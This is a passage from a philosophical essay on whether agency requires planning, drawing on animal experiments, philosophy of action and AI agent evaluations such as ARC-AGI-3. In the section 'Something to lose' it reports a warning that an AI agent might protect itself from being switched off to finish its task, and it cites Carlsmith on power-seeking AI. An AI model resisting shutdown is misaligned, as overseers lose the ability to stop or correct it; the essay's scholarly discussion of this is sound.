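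OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, keeping only its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI was testing its own product, and it changed both settings at once, so the result doesn't show how much each one contributed.

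The lower scores are therefore poor evidence that these models can't plan. A model can fail at a game because its harness discards its work, and a person who forgot every few minutes what they were trying to do would also play badly. Similarly, gibbons once failed tasks with sticks because they couldn't pick the sticks up.

The high score is better evidence of planning than a long time horizon is, because ARC-AGI-3 counts moves, and an agent that finished by trial and error would need more moves than a person. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who completed each level. In the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer moves than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more moves than people.

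The score still combines several abilities, since a player may save moves by learning the rules quickly and then need only a short plan. The games are also closed and predictable, so a plan that works in Astra's notes will work on the screen.

Neither of these harnesses chose a move or compared two outcomes. They stored text and gave it back, as a notebook does. If anything planned, it was the model, though it could not have planned as well without the storage.

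The answer is different for a third harness, called PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and model the patrols, and it used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. Ordinary code that Astra had written therefore carried out at least some of the search, and ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, similarly attributes much of the recent growth in time horizons to tools and harnesses rather than to larger models.

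### Do written plans guide what an agent does?

Some of Astra's notes look like plans. In one game it wrote `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, an ordered list of changes to coloured mechanisms. A list like this is much easier to read than the activity of a rat's place cells, but in both cases we still need to find out whether the agent acts on it.

Language models are trained on many plans and can write one just because a plan usually comes next in that kind of text. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its final answer by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake into it. The answer changed often on some tasks but seldom on others, where the reasoning had mostly accompanied an answer the model would have given anyway. The experiment used questions with a single answer rather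 than long tasks with tools, but the method would suit those too.

A model's written reasoning is more likely to matter when the task is too hard to do without it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough estimate that Astra's 50% horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes when it must answer without first writing out its reasoning (its "chain of thought", or CoT), though on a different set of tasks from METR's. For a problem that takes a person five minutes, a written plan may therefore contribute little, and any look-ahead can happen inside the network. The model probably does depend on what it has written when the job would take a person a day.

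The ARC-AGI-3 results support this for long games, since both models played much worse when the harness kept less of their past text. But removing all the reasoning is imprecise, like disabling a rat's hippocampus, because it removes the plan together with everything the model had learned about the rules. A more precise test would replace only the plan in Astra's notes with another that also solves the level. The written plan was guiding Astra if it then took the new route, but only recorded a decision made elsewhere if Astra kept to the old one.

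An agent can follow its notes faithfully without planning as it acts. A cook who reads "add the eggs" and adds them is reacting to the text. Whoever wrote the recipe did the planning, if they compared it with other ways of making the cake. An AI agent can do both, planning a list of actions in one step and then reacting to that list for the next fifty. Its behavior when the list stops making sense is better evidence of whether it plans, because a cook who only follows the recipe will keep adding eggs after the customer has asked for a cake without them.

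### Controls from animal experiments

Researchers could use a devaluation test to check whether an AI agent represents what each step of a task is for. Suppose an agent is preparing a report and a set of slides for the same meeting, and halfway through it gets a message saying that nobody needs the slides. If it represents the purpose of each step, it should drop the steps that served only the slides, including ones the message doesn't mention, and keep any that the report also needs. In other runs, the agent should get an equally long message about something irrelevant, since any interruption might disturb its work. The tools should give no hint about which steps have become pointless, because the agent could then react to the hint instead of working it out. Rats in devaluation tests get no food for the same reason, since feedback during the test could teach them to change their behaviour.

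Experimenters can remove the future problem just as easily. Boeckle and colleagues proposed destroying the apparatus in front of a crow to see whether it would still take the stone. Similarly, an experimenter could tell an AI agent that has been collecting passwords for a later step that the step has been cancelled. If the agent keeps collecting them, it may have learned only that passwords tend to be useful. In a finer version, based on Bräuer and Call's test with apes, the later step would require eight items, one or none, and the experimenter would count how many the agent prepares.

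The test should offer several familiar and useful tools, so that the agent can't succeed by choosing the one most common in its training text. In the crow experiment, the most rewarded tool was the wrong choice, and a test of an AI agent could likewise make the most popular software for a job wrong for the task.

Long delays don't test AI systems as well as they test animals. A raven had to remember a token overnight, through a delay of seventeen hours, but a harness can store a conversation for a year and the model will process it as if no time had passed. Filling the conversation with other work until the harness condenses or deletes the early parts would be a closer equivalent to the raven's delay.

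AI agents have a large advantage over animals as test subjects. An ape has only one first trial, but researchers can reset an AI agent to exactly the same state and run it a thousand times. Every run is a first trial as long as the harness keeps no notes between runs. Researchers can also change a single sentence in the agent's notes and leave everything else the same, which isn't possible with an animal.

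The agent's history is harder to control. Kabadayi and Osvath knew roughly how often each raven had used the stone, but a language model may have been trained on thousands of similar problems and on published descriptions of the test. Disguising the words, as PlanBench does, or inventing a new game helps, but neither guarantees that the model hasn't learned a rule that happens to fit.

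## Does an agent have to plan?

If better experiments one day show that ravens don't plan, a raven that takes a stone might still be acting, depending on what agency requires. Philosophers disagree about this. Under some theories even bacteria are agents, while other theories may apply only to people.

### A spider crossing a table

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that any account of action has to cover spiders as well as people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (2002) explains that a spider walking across a table directly controls its legs and moves them to get somewhere. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill, in *Mind and Reality Lecture 11*, contrasts this with a spider that someone picks up and moves across its web, in which case the spider travels without doing anything.

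Many philosophers, following Donald Davidson, hold that intention is what makes a movement an action. As Butterfill reconstructs his argument, Frankfurt objects that the difference between acting and merely being moved is the same in spiders as in people. Spiders have no intentions, so intention can't explain the difference in them, and therefore can't explain it in us. The argument works equally well against a planning requirement if spiders have no plans.

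Some spiders may plan ahead. *Portia*, a jumping spider that hunts other spiders, often takes a detour to its prey. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine describes how one *Portia* failed to lure a spider out of the middle of its web and disappeared for about an hour. It then reappeared on a rock above the web and lowered itself on a thread to catch the other spider.

Experiments make such stories more credible. *Arthropod Intelligence?* describes one in which a *Portia* on top of a tower could see lures made from prey spiders in one place and dead leaves in another. To reach the lures without getting wet, it had to climb down and first walk directly away from them. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* reports a similar test of 15 species of jumping spider. The spiders could no longer see or smell the prey after climbing down, but every species chose the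 right path more often than chance would predict.

The spiders seemed to focus on the start of the correct path as they came down, so they may have remembered only where to go first. They still had to pick out that spot from the top of the tower, which may have involved comparing where the two paths led. We can no longer safely assume that no spider plans.

Frankfurt needs only one creature that acts without planning, so he could replace the spider with something simpler. One candidate is the paramecium, a single-celled organism that swims by beating thousands of tiny hairs in a coordinated way. In his 2009 account of "primitive agency", Tyler Burge counts this swimming as agency because the whole organism produces the movement. Digestion doesn't count because only part of the organism carries it out. The paramecium needs no intentions to act, and in Burge's view it doesn't need perception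 either.

Burge's emphasis on the whole organism also helps with a gap in Frankfurt's account, which defines action as behaviour that an agent guides. Butterfill points out that a web guides a spider's steps, a road guides a driver, and the wheels of an exercise bike guide your legs if someone straps you in and turns them. Frankfurt must mean guidance that comes from the agent, but that is close to what he set out to explain. Burge's answer is still incomplete, because shivering involves muscles all over the body and keeps an animal warm, yet few people would call it an action.

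One could also deny that the difference is the same in spiders and people. In *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*, Butterfill considers the possibility that intentions guide people while some other kind of representation guides spiders. There would then be two separate differences that resemble each other. This would protect the claim that human action requires intention, or planning, but it would also mean accepting that spiders have a sort of agency that requires neither.

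### Why a bacterium acts and a tremor doesn't

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde require more of an agent than Frankfurt and Burge do. They say an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings as an individual, be an active source of its interactions with them, and regulate those interactions by a norm of its own. They apply these conditions to several cases.

| Case | An individual? | Active source? | Meets its own norm? | Agent? |
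|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The hardest condition to pin down is being an active source. Energy use doesn't settle it, because a gliding bird spends very little and lets the wind carry it. Nor does the movement itself, since someone diving off a cliff falls in almost the same way as someone who slips. Barandiaran and colleagues express the difference in three equations:

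dS/dt = F(S, E), under conditions Q

dE/dt = G(S, E), under conditions Q

Δp = H(S), for a limited time, where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent and E is the state of its environment. In the first two equations, each affects the other and neither has a special role. The third equation makes the relationship asymmetric, because the agent can change some of the conditions under which the two interact. For example, a diver on the edge of a cliff tenses a few muscles and goes from standing on rock to falling through air. Gravity pulls the diver down, but the diver caused the change.

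Neither these equations nor the norm includes a term for a later state that the agent represents. A bacterium is a network of chemical processes that depend on one another to continue, and its swimming counts as regulation because it helps keep some of them going. A bacterium can meet that condition without representing what will happen if it stops swimming.

Robots have much more difficulty meeting the definition. A robot's designers decide its boundary and what counts as success, whereas a living cell rebuilds its own boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* takes the definition to require a metabolism, which would rule out present artificial systems. But Barandiaran and colleagues say explicitly that life is sufficient but not necessary for agency, and that patterns of brain activity or social habits might sustain themselves in a similar way. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore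 I Live?*, notes that the three conditions do not mention being alive. Either way, a robot that doesn't meet the conditions fails because it doesn't sustain itself, and a better planner wouldn't change that.

### Must an agent have learned?

Patrick Butlin, who works on agency in AI systems, requires something closer to planning, which Dung explains in *Understanding Artificial Agency*. Some outcomes have only "instrumental value", meaning that they are worth pursuing only because they make a later outcome possible. For example, a key may be worth fetching only because it gives access to what is behind a door. A system that is sensitive to instrumental value can take a step that brings no reward in itself. Butlin counts such behaviour as agency only if the system has learned the connection between the step and the later outcome.

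This restriction excludes the way *E. coli* prepares for maltose, because evolution fixed the connection and no individual bacterium can revise it. Dung accepts the restriction because he thinks planning adds to agency only when it brings some flexibility.

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, gives a different argument for requiring learning. An agent needs control over what it does, and it has control only if the mechanism behind its behaviour belongs to it. Räz thinks a mechanism comes to belong to an agent through learning. His example is a small program that defends a line against an attacker. The attacker shows an arrow and then moves one step left or right, and the program blocks the attack if it moves the same way. At first the arrows have no meaning for the program. Each success strengthens the connection between the arrow shown and the move made, so control gradually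 passes from the programmer to the program.

The argument explains why we might credit a trained program with more agency than one that follows a fixed list of rules, but it seems too strong as a condition on all agency. Räz accepts that nobody is an agent at birth. The same reasoning implies that a newly hatched spider walking across a table isn't acting, while an older spider making the same movements is, provided it has learned something about walking.

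Learned sensitivity to instrumental value requires much less than planning, if planning means comparing later states. Lind's simulated ravens have this sensitivity, although they store only learned values.

### Where planning enters

In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), the psychologist Michael Tomasello arranges animals by how they control their behaviour. His goal-directed agents, for which lizards are the model, pursue a goal, monitor their progress and can hold back from acting. Intentional agents, such as squirrels, imagine what they might do and what would come of it before they choose. Rational agents, such as great apes, can also monitor and revise their own decisions. (People add a further kind of agency, in which groups hold their members to shared standards.)

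Planning first appears at the second stage of Tomasello's scheme, so an animal can be an agent without planning. He also uses "goal-directed" in a weaker sense than psychologists do when they apply it to rats that pass the devaluation test, since a lizard can pursue a goal without working out what each action is now worth. His scheme is more convincing as an account of how abilities build on one another than as a way to sort species. For example, a *Portia* spider that chooses its route from the top of a tower would fit poorly in the same group as lizards.

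Davidson's view of action is more demanding than Tomasello's first stage, but it doesn't require planning either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that an event is an action if it is intentional under some description. Someone who turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar has done both things, because turning on the light was intentional. In Davidson's early work, a person could have an intention without comparing possible futures. They needed only a suitable desire and belief, such as wanting to see and believing that the switch would help.

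In 1987, Michael Bratman made plans central to his account of intention. He argued that an intention is more than a desire combined with a belief, because it commits a person to a course of action. Suppose you decide on Monday to take the train to see your sister on Friday. You stop considering whether to go, you turn down a dinner on Friday evening, and you eventually have to buy a ticket. A desire to see her would not by itself make you do any of this.

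Bratman argues that people need such commitments because they have limited time to think and must coordinate with one another and with their own later selves. Nobody could arrange a visit if they reopened every decision whenever a new consideration came up. In later work he added policies about which desires to treat as reasons. For instance, a person might resolve never to let a wish for revenge count in a decision about a colleague. He thinks such policies help hold a person's identity together over time and that they explain what it is for someone to take a stand on their own motives.

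Bratman's definition of planning is more demanding than the one used in the animal experiments. By the experiments' standard, an ape that compares a straw with a grape and takes the straw has planned, even if it would compare them again a minute later. Bratman also requires the planner to treat the choice as settled unless it has a good reason to reconsider. The experiments didn't show whether an ape that keeps its straw for 70 minutes is sticking to a decision or repeatedly making the same choice.

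### Five scales instead of one line

Dung describes a system's agency along five dimensions instead of looking for a single point at which agency begins. He gives examples of what a system needs to rate above zero on each dimension.

| Dimension | What it covers | Minimal examples |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | seeking some states and avoiding others | all living beings, a chess program |
| Autonomy | starting its own behaviour, learning about the world | all animals, a game-playing program that learns |
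| Efficacy | affecting the world without someone else's help | all animals, some robots |
| Planning | learned sensitivity to instrumental value, long-term plans | scrub-jays, reinforcement learners |
| Intentionality | acting for reasons and reflecting on them | people, perhaps some animals |

A system can score high on one dimension and low on another. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, scores low on efficacy and high on the others. A chatbot that only produces text also has low efficacy, because it can't change anything until a person acts on what it writes. Dung therefore ranks one system above another in agency only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A spider and a person with locked-in syndrome can't be ranked, because the spider scores higher on efficacy and the person scores higher on planning.

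Dung treats goal-directedness as the only necessary dimension of agency. A robot that chose its movements at random could start moving without help and knock things over, but it would not be pursuing a goal. On Dung's account, then, an agent does not have to plan, but planning makes a system more of an agent because its behavior depends less on its immediate surroundings.

He deliberately sets a low entry level for planning. Reinforcement learners reach it because training rewards them for the total they collect over time, so they learn to pass up a small reward now if that leads to a larger one later. Scrub-jays reach it even if the sceptics are right about the caching experiments. They learn to stop hiding food that always spoils before they return, which requires them to connect an action with a later result but doesn't require foresight.

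The word "planning" is misleading at the bottom of the planning scale in Dung's profile. Further up, a system scores higher the further ahead it can plan, but that distance is a poor guide to how the system chooses. Someone using the profile would do better to record separately how long a system's behaviour takes to produce its benefits and whether the system compares outcomes at all.

### Acting without a plan

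Much of what people do is hard to explain as following a plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of driving a car, improvising jazz and taking part in a conversation, where people respond skilfully to what happens without deliberating. Some philosophers conclude that such behaviour needs no mental representations, let alone plans.

Defenders of the standard view reply that skilled behaviour usually serves a longer-term intention. A pianist who doesn't plan each note may still have planned to play at the club tonight. Habits and skills do often serve plans, but this doesn't show that a plan is what makes each movement an action. Suppose someone sets out for the shops on Saturday and, out of habit, drives to the office. Turning towards the office defeated her plan, but it was still something she did, whereas a skid would have been something that happened to her.

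Other actions are not part of a wider plan. Kent Bach, writing in the same year as Frankfurt, gave the examples of scratching an itch and ducking under a flying object, which people do too automatically for them to be intentional. One possible reply is that everyone has a standing intention to avoid being hit, but Bratman thought it unclear whether this kind of reply would work. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) notes that philosophers have recently extended Frankfurt's idea of guidance to automatic and habitual actions, but it criticises their versions.

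Robots can do some tasks that take several steps without a plan. In the late 1980s, Rodney Brooks's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built Herbert, a robot that collected empty drinks cans from offices. No part of it held a plan for fetching a can. One routine drove the robot until it was lined up with a can, but sent no message to the arm. The arm started to move when its own routines detected that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed when something broke a beam of light between its fingers, and then the arm pulled back. If a person put a can in the hand, Herbert would grip it and carry on as though it had found the can itself.

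Herbert shows that behaviour can look purposeful and cope with surprises without any representation of what comes next. It doesn't show that agency is possible without planning, because anyone who thinks agency requires planning will deny that Herbert is an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues would also have to deny it, for the unrelated reason that Herbert doesn't maintain itself. People are better test cases, since few would doubt that a person who ducks has done something.

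Herbert's success doesn't extend to everything people do, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that deliberation about the future and commitment to a long-term plan are difficult to explain without representations. Herbert can sense a can in an office, but a person planning next year's holiday can't yet sense the holiday.

### Choosing for a future one can't imagine

After a motorcycle accident, a man known as K.C. could not remember events in his own life or imagine future ones. In 2012 Donna Kwan, Carl Craver and colleagues tested whether he could still make decisions about the future by having him choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Most people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, and they do so fairly consistently.

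K.C. did the same. His choices were as consistent as those of the people he was compared with, and he discounted later rewards at a rate within their range. Yet he couldn't imagine what he would do with the money or explain why he sometimes preferred to wait.

If agency required mental time travel, K.C. would not have been an agent when he made these choices, which is very hard to accept. The result is much weaker evidence against a planning requirement, because K.C. could understand that one option paid more but came later, and compare the two on that basis without picturing either. He may also have relied on attitudes to money and waiting that he had formed before the accident.

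K.C.'s task was also undemanding, because the researchers gave him both options and he didn't have to think of them himself or keep to a choice over the following days. The study tested only one man. It shows that a person can choose sensibly about the future without being able to imagine it, but it doesn't show how much K.C. could have planned on his own.

### Able to plan, but not planning

Someone who thinks agency requires planning can accept the examples of the driver, the pianist and the person who ducks. They can reply that agency is a capacity, and that a creature can have a capacity without using it, just as someone who knows Spanish still knows it while asleep. On this view, people are agents because they can plan, and what they do automatically counts as action because a planner does it.

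The standard view of agency also applies its requirement to the creature rather than to each act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it holds that a being can exercise agency if it is able to act intentionally, and that many of the things it then does are unintentional. So a planning requirement isn't suspect just because it applies to the creature too.

The ability to plan can't explain why ducking is something a person does, in the relevant sense, while sneezing is not, because a person who sneezes is just as able to plan as one who ducks. To explain the difference we need something like Frankfurt's guidance, and once we have that, it is unclear why a creature that guides its movements but can't plan should not count as acting.

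The same point applies to young children. A one-year-old who reaches for a cup, misses and adjusts her hand is guiding her movement just as an adult would. If she can't yet plan, the reply implies that she isn't acting. An ability to plan that she will have in three years doesn't explain how she guides her hand today, even if one counts her as an agent because of it.

*Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that richer kinds of practical thought, including the kind Bratman describes, presuppose a more basic power to start and control one's own movements. Adding plans would not fix a theory that can't explain this power.

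### A condition or a mark of something richer

The case against planning as a condition of all agency is therefore strong. But it doesn't affect Bratman's claim that planning marks a richer kind, which he calls "full-blown agency". A spider that walks across a table without planning is not a counterexample to that claim. Pacherie suggests in *Agency* (2026) how the two claims came to be confused. Philosophers have usually taken human intentional action as their model, which makes it difficult to say anything positive about simpler forms of agency.

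Planning lets a creature act on something other than its present situation. A creature that only guides its movements can reach for food it senses, while one that compares future states can take a tool to a place where there is no food yet. If it can also commit to a plan, it can promise to do something next month and arrange the weeks before then accordingly. A creature that lacks either ability may still be acting.

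The Canada jays that stored food where food was usually available gave no sign of planning for the morning, but each still picked up the food, carried it somewhere and hid it. Those were actions by almost any of these accounts. A failed planning test is therefore evidence only against a richer kind of agency, and only if the test was fair to the animal.

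## Is a system that plans therefore an agent?

A satellite navigator plans, by the definition used here, yet few people would say that it acts. It stores a map as a network of junctions joined by roads, each with an expected travel time. When a driver enters a destination, it adds up the times along the possible routes and shows the quickest. If a jam forms ahead, it compares the remaining routes again. It therefore represents later states, compares them and chooses its next instruction accordingly. Experiments have not firmly established that any jay does all three.

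Either planning isn't enough for agency, or the navigator has some agency that people overlook. One way to find out is to look for a feature that agents have and the navigator lacks. If that feature makes the difference, adding it to the navigator should produce an agent, and a person who lost it should stop acting.

### Goals of its own

One objection to counting a planning system as an agent is that it may work out how to reach a goal without choosing the goal, as a navigator plans a route to the driver's destination. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) raise this kind of objection against AI systems in general in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*. They define basic agency as goal-directed action that responds to the environment, and they credit bacteria with it. In their view, current AI systems don't meet this definition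 because designers fix in advance what the systems optimise.

In their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton accept that people set most of the end goals of AI agents, much as a passenger tells a driverless taxi where to go. But the system can form its own sub-goals. Their example is an AI agent that has to buy a cinema ticket for a certain evening. Nobody tells it to look up showtimes and reviews or to consider what its user has liked before, but it can work out that it needs this information and find it. A navigation system, by contrast, has sub-goals only in the sense that its route passes through junctions.

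A goal's origin is a poor test of whose goal it is. A person who makes lunch is acting even though nobody chooses to get hungry, and a jay that buries a nut is acting even though it inherited the urge to hide food. A bacterium didn't choose its goals either. For Formosa and colleagues, the relevant difference seems to be that the bacterium has something at stake, because its swimming helps keep it alive.

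One view sets a higher standard for autonomous agency, which is the ability to examine and revise one's own values. It compares AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values that the systems can't critically revise. This may show a lack of autonomy, but it doesn't show a lack of agency, because someone who took all her values from an oppressive upbringing still acts on them.

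### Learning, initiative and effects

A navigation system that updates its travel-time estimates after every journey gives better directions, but it doesn't seem any more like an agent. Conversely, a person who could no longer form memories would still be acting when she poured a glass of water.

Formosa and colleagues object that language models can't learn from experience as it happens. A model's parameters usually do stay fixed after training, although Chai and Railton mention newer methods that keep adjusting a model while it works. An AI agent can also adapt within a task without changing its parameters, as models did in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. It loses what it learned afterwards unless the harness stores it.

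Initiative doesn't separate agents from other systems either. An alarm clock starts by itself every morning, but it isn't an agent. A firefighter is still an agent while waiting for a call, and most AI agents wait for a request or a scheduled time, just as a navigation system waits for a destination.

Connecting the navigator to the steering wheel makes a bigger difference. The route search could stay the same, but many people would now say that the car turned left, rather than that someone turned it. Formosa and colleagues accept that a vehicle that finds its own way has a basic "machine autonomy" that a remote-controlled car lacks, but they don't think this amounts to genuine agency. AI agents can similarly affect the world through tool calls that send a message or buy a ticket.

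Direct effects aren't enough for agency, since a thermostat has them, and they aren't necessary either, since a general who only gives orders acts without them. The steering adds a plan that controls movement and that the system corrects as it goes. This is close to the guidance that Frankfurt says makes a spider's walking an action.

### Something to lose

Nothing happens to a navigation system if the driver arrives late. Barandiaran and colleagues would say it has no norm of its own, because its continued existence doesn't depend on how well it performs.

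In *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, Longin (2020) argues that AI systems already meet all three of Barandiaran's conditions. They have a boundary, because their programming must separate them from their surroundings. They are active, because they use computing resources to affect those surroundings. They have a norm, because their designers program them to reach a goal such as making fewer errors.

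This conclusion is hasty because, as Longin himself explains, the norm has to come from the system, and a goal that a programmer wrote doesn't obviously qualify. Spending energy doesn't make something the source of an action either, as the gliding bird shows. Longin's reading would also make agents of the navigator and every program that sorts medical scans. He considers the minimal definition too broad and instead proposes a scale, with intermediate kinds of agency between simple interaction and intentional action. One intermediate kind would cover systems that can track what others are trying to do without representing their beliefs as such.

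Current AI agents have no obvious stake in their tasks. Chai and Railton warn that an AI agent might protect itself from being switched off, but it would do so to finish its task, whereas a bacterium's survival serves no further task.

The sceptics think that agency requires a stake of this kind, but some ordinary actions seem to lack one. Someone who fills in a stranger's questionnaire, with nothing to gain or lose, is still acting. As a living being she has plenty at stake in general, but that is also true when she hiccups, so it can't explain why filling in the form is an action and hiccuping isn't.

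The table compares the navigator with an AI agent built on a language model.

| Feature | Satellite navigator | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The driver sets the destination | A user sets the task, and the agent forms sub-goals |
| Learning | It may update travel times | It adapts during a task, usually without changing the model |
| Initiative | It reroutes unasked once it has a destination | It chooses its own steps once a request or schedule starts it |
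| Effects | Only through the driver | Direct, through tools |
| Stake | None | None that is obvious |

No single row makes the navigator an agent, which gives some support to treating agency as a matter of degree. Chai and Railton take this approach, using seven capacities: representation, goals, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning and autonomy. Their example of a system with low levels of these capacities is a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and starts up from time to time to check for dust. They see little reason to deny it some claim to being an agent, since its movements serve a task, unlike those of a speck of dust in a draught.

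A profile of the navigator would show good planning inside its map and little of any other capacity. Like Dung's five dimensions, such a profile describes the case better than a yes-or-no answer. It doesn't settle how much of each capacity a system needs for the label "agent" to be informative.

### Planning for someone else

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) defines "agentic planning" to pick out the AI systems that might seek power because it would help them achieve their objectives. Under this definition, a system engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make plans that serve its objectives, and then carries them out.

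He does not require most of the features in the table. The system need not keep learning, have its own goals between tasks or have any particular range of actions, and one that only answers questions can qualify. He counts various self-driving cars and the game-playing programs MuZero and AlphaGo, but not thermostats, forest fires or balls rolling downhill. He is unsure about AlphaStar, which carried out long strategies in the video game StarCraft, because it might have done so without representing their consequences.

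Carlsmith doesn't classify a navigator on its own. He mentions route planning only as something self-driving cars do with a fairly poor model of the world. Whether a navigator fits his definition depends on what it compares. MuZero compares moves it will make itself, whereas a navigator compares journeys a driver might make and has no model of how the driver will respond to its instructions. A human travel agent also plans journeys for others, but she can consider how a particular customer will cope, and may avoid a ten-minute connection because she doubts he will manage it. The navigator arguably carries out none of its plans, so it seems to fall outside the definition, while a car that follows the same route by itself falls inside it.

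A language model doesn't qualify as an agent just because it writes an excellent business plan on request. It would have to produce the text as a way of choosing outputs that promote its objectives, and Carlsmith points out that the text may not show whether it did. The case is stronger for a language-model agent that chooses between tool calls by representing what each would lead to. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play in unfamiliar games suggests that this sometimes happens.

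He doesn't require any particular calculation inside the system, only that it come close enough to planning for people to predict its behaviour by treating it as a planner. This standard is convenient for someone who wants to foresee danger, but it is loose, because Lind's simulated ravens also behave much as planners would until someone makes the reward worthless.

### If its actions had different effects

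*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter test, under which an agent is a system that would change how it chooses if its actions affected the world differently.

They illustrate this with a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and slides the other way otherwise. There is cheese on the right with a probability of 90%, and on the left if not. Its chances of getting the cheese are:

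going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

So the mouse should go right. If someone changes the odds so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, the two results swap, and a mouse that knows this should go left. It should also go left if the cheese's odds stay the same but the ice now carries the mouse the wrong way 75% of the time. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe blocks it as well as an agent could, but it wouldn't adjust if the pipe were wider.

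Passing the test doesn't require planning, because the mouse may learn about the change over many trials. A model-free learner can also pass, but more slowly.

Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would act differently when its actions had different effects. A thermostat alone fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat keeps switching it on in a cold room and makes the room colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they say that a program that has stopped learning usually fails alone but passes when considered together with its training.

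They don't discuss navigators, but their test can be applied to them. A navigator seems to pass when it receives a report of a closed road and picks another route. But suppose the driver always turns the opposite way from what it recommends. A passenger who wanted to arrive would soon start saying "left" when she meant right. The navigator would keep saying "right" and work out a new route after every wrong turn. It adapts to changes in the roads but not to changes in the effect of its instructions, which are its only actions.

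An experimenter could give a language-model agent a similar problem by swapping the commands for archiving and deleting files. If told about the swap, an agent that represents what the commands do should use "delete" on the files it needs to archive. If not told, it could discover the swap by checking what happened to the first file. A capable agent would probably pass this simple version, whereas a fixed script would keep running "archive" and deleting files. The experiment resembles the psychologists' check on whether an animal knows what pressing a lever achieves. A harder version could change an effect that appears only several steps later.

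It is less clear what passing the test would prove. The agent's parameters don't change when it reads the message, so one could say it follows a single fixed policy that already covers swapped commands. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes a related criticism of the formal version of the test. That version separates ordinary variables, such as where the mouse goes, from "mechanism" variables, which determine how the ordinary ones depend on each other. But Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes a variable a mechanism. Their procedure finds an agent in one version of an example and none in another, although the two are essentially the same causal model. The message about the commands could likewise count as an observation or as a change of mechanism.

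*Measuring Goal-Directedness* also describes the procedure as theoretical rather than practical. It is still useful as a thought experiment because it shows a difference between the navigator and the language-model agent that comparing only the quality of their plans would not reveal.

### What behaviour leaves open

Both tests rely heavily on what a system does or would do. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, argue that behaviour alone can't settle whether a system is an agent. Researchers who infer agency only from behaviour can't distinguish an agent from a good imitation, because the imitation meets their standard too.

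They add that a system can have an ability that its behaviour doesn't show. For example, the best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards. But this example supports a weaker conclusion than theirs, because her skill would show over a thousand more hands. Their better argument is that different processes can produce the same behaviour, as with a raven that plans and one that follows learned values.

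Kagan and colleagues propose a condition for agency based on how a system processes information, and they distinguish three classes. Systems in the first class have no memory and turn inputs directly into outputs. Those in the second have memory but process information by fixed rules. Only in the third class does the system's own activity change the rules, which they consider necessary for agency, though not sufficient.

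The classes are hard to apply. Kagan and colleagues list classical on/off thermostats as an example of the first class and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also only switch on and off, as an example of the second. A language-model agent is even harder to classify. The model applies the same calculation at every step, with the growing text as its memory, which suggests the second class. But the message about the swapped commands changes how the model treats every later mention of "delete", and one could call that a new rule.

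Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, recommends using evidence from both behaviour and internal structure because each has a typical failing. People who judge by behaviour see agency too easily, even in simple shapes moving around a screen, while people who look for the right internal structure tend to demand whatever humans or animals happen to have. Wong doesn't claim that present AI systems are agents, but he leaves the possibility open and expects that artificial agency might look very different from agency in humans and animals.

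Some experiments already examine both a system's internal processing and its behavior. Bush and colleagues found a route represented inside a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. When they altered that representation, the network followed the new route. This result is much better evidence of how the network chooses its moves than its score on the puzzles is.

### Plans that anyone can copy

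A behavior is useful as a marker of planning only if systems that cannot plan rarely show it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the systems tested can plan. If 90% of the planners and 80% of the others can write a convincing wedding plan, then a system that writes one has about a 53% probability of being able to plan, up from 50%. If 90% of the planners and only 10% of the others can solve a certain new puzzle, solving it raises the probability to 90%.

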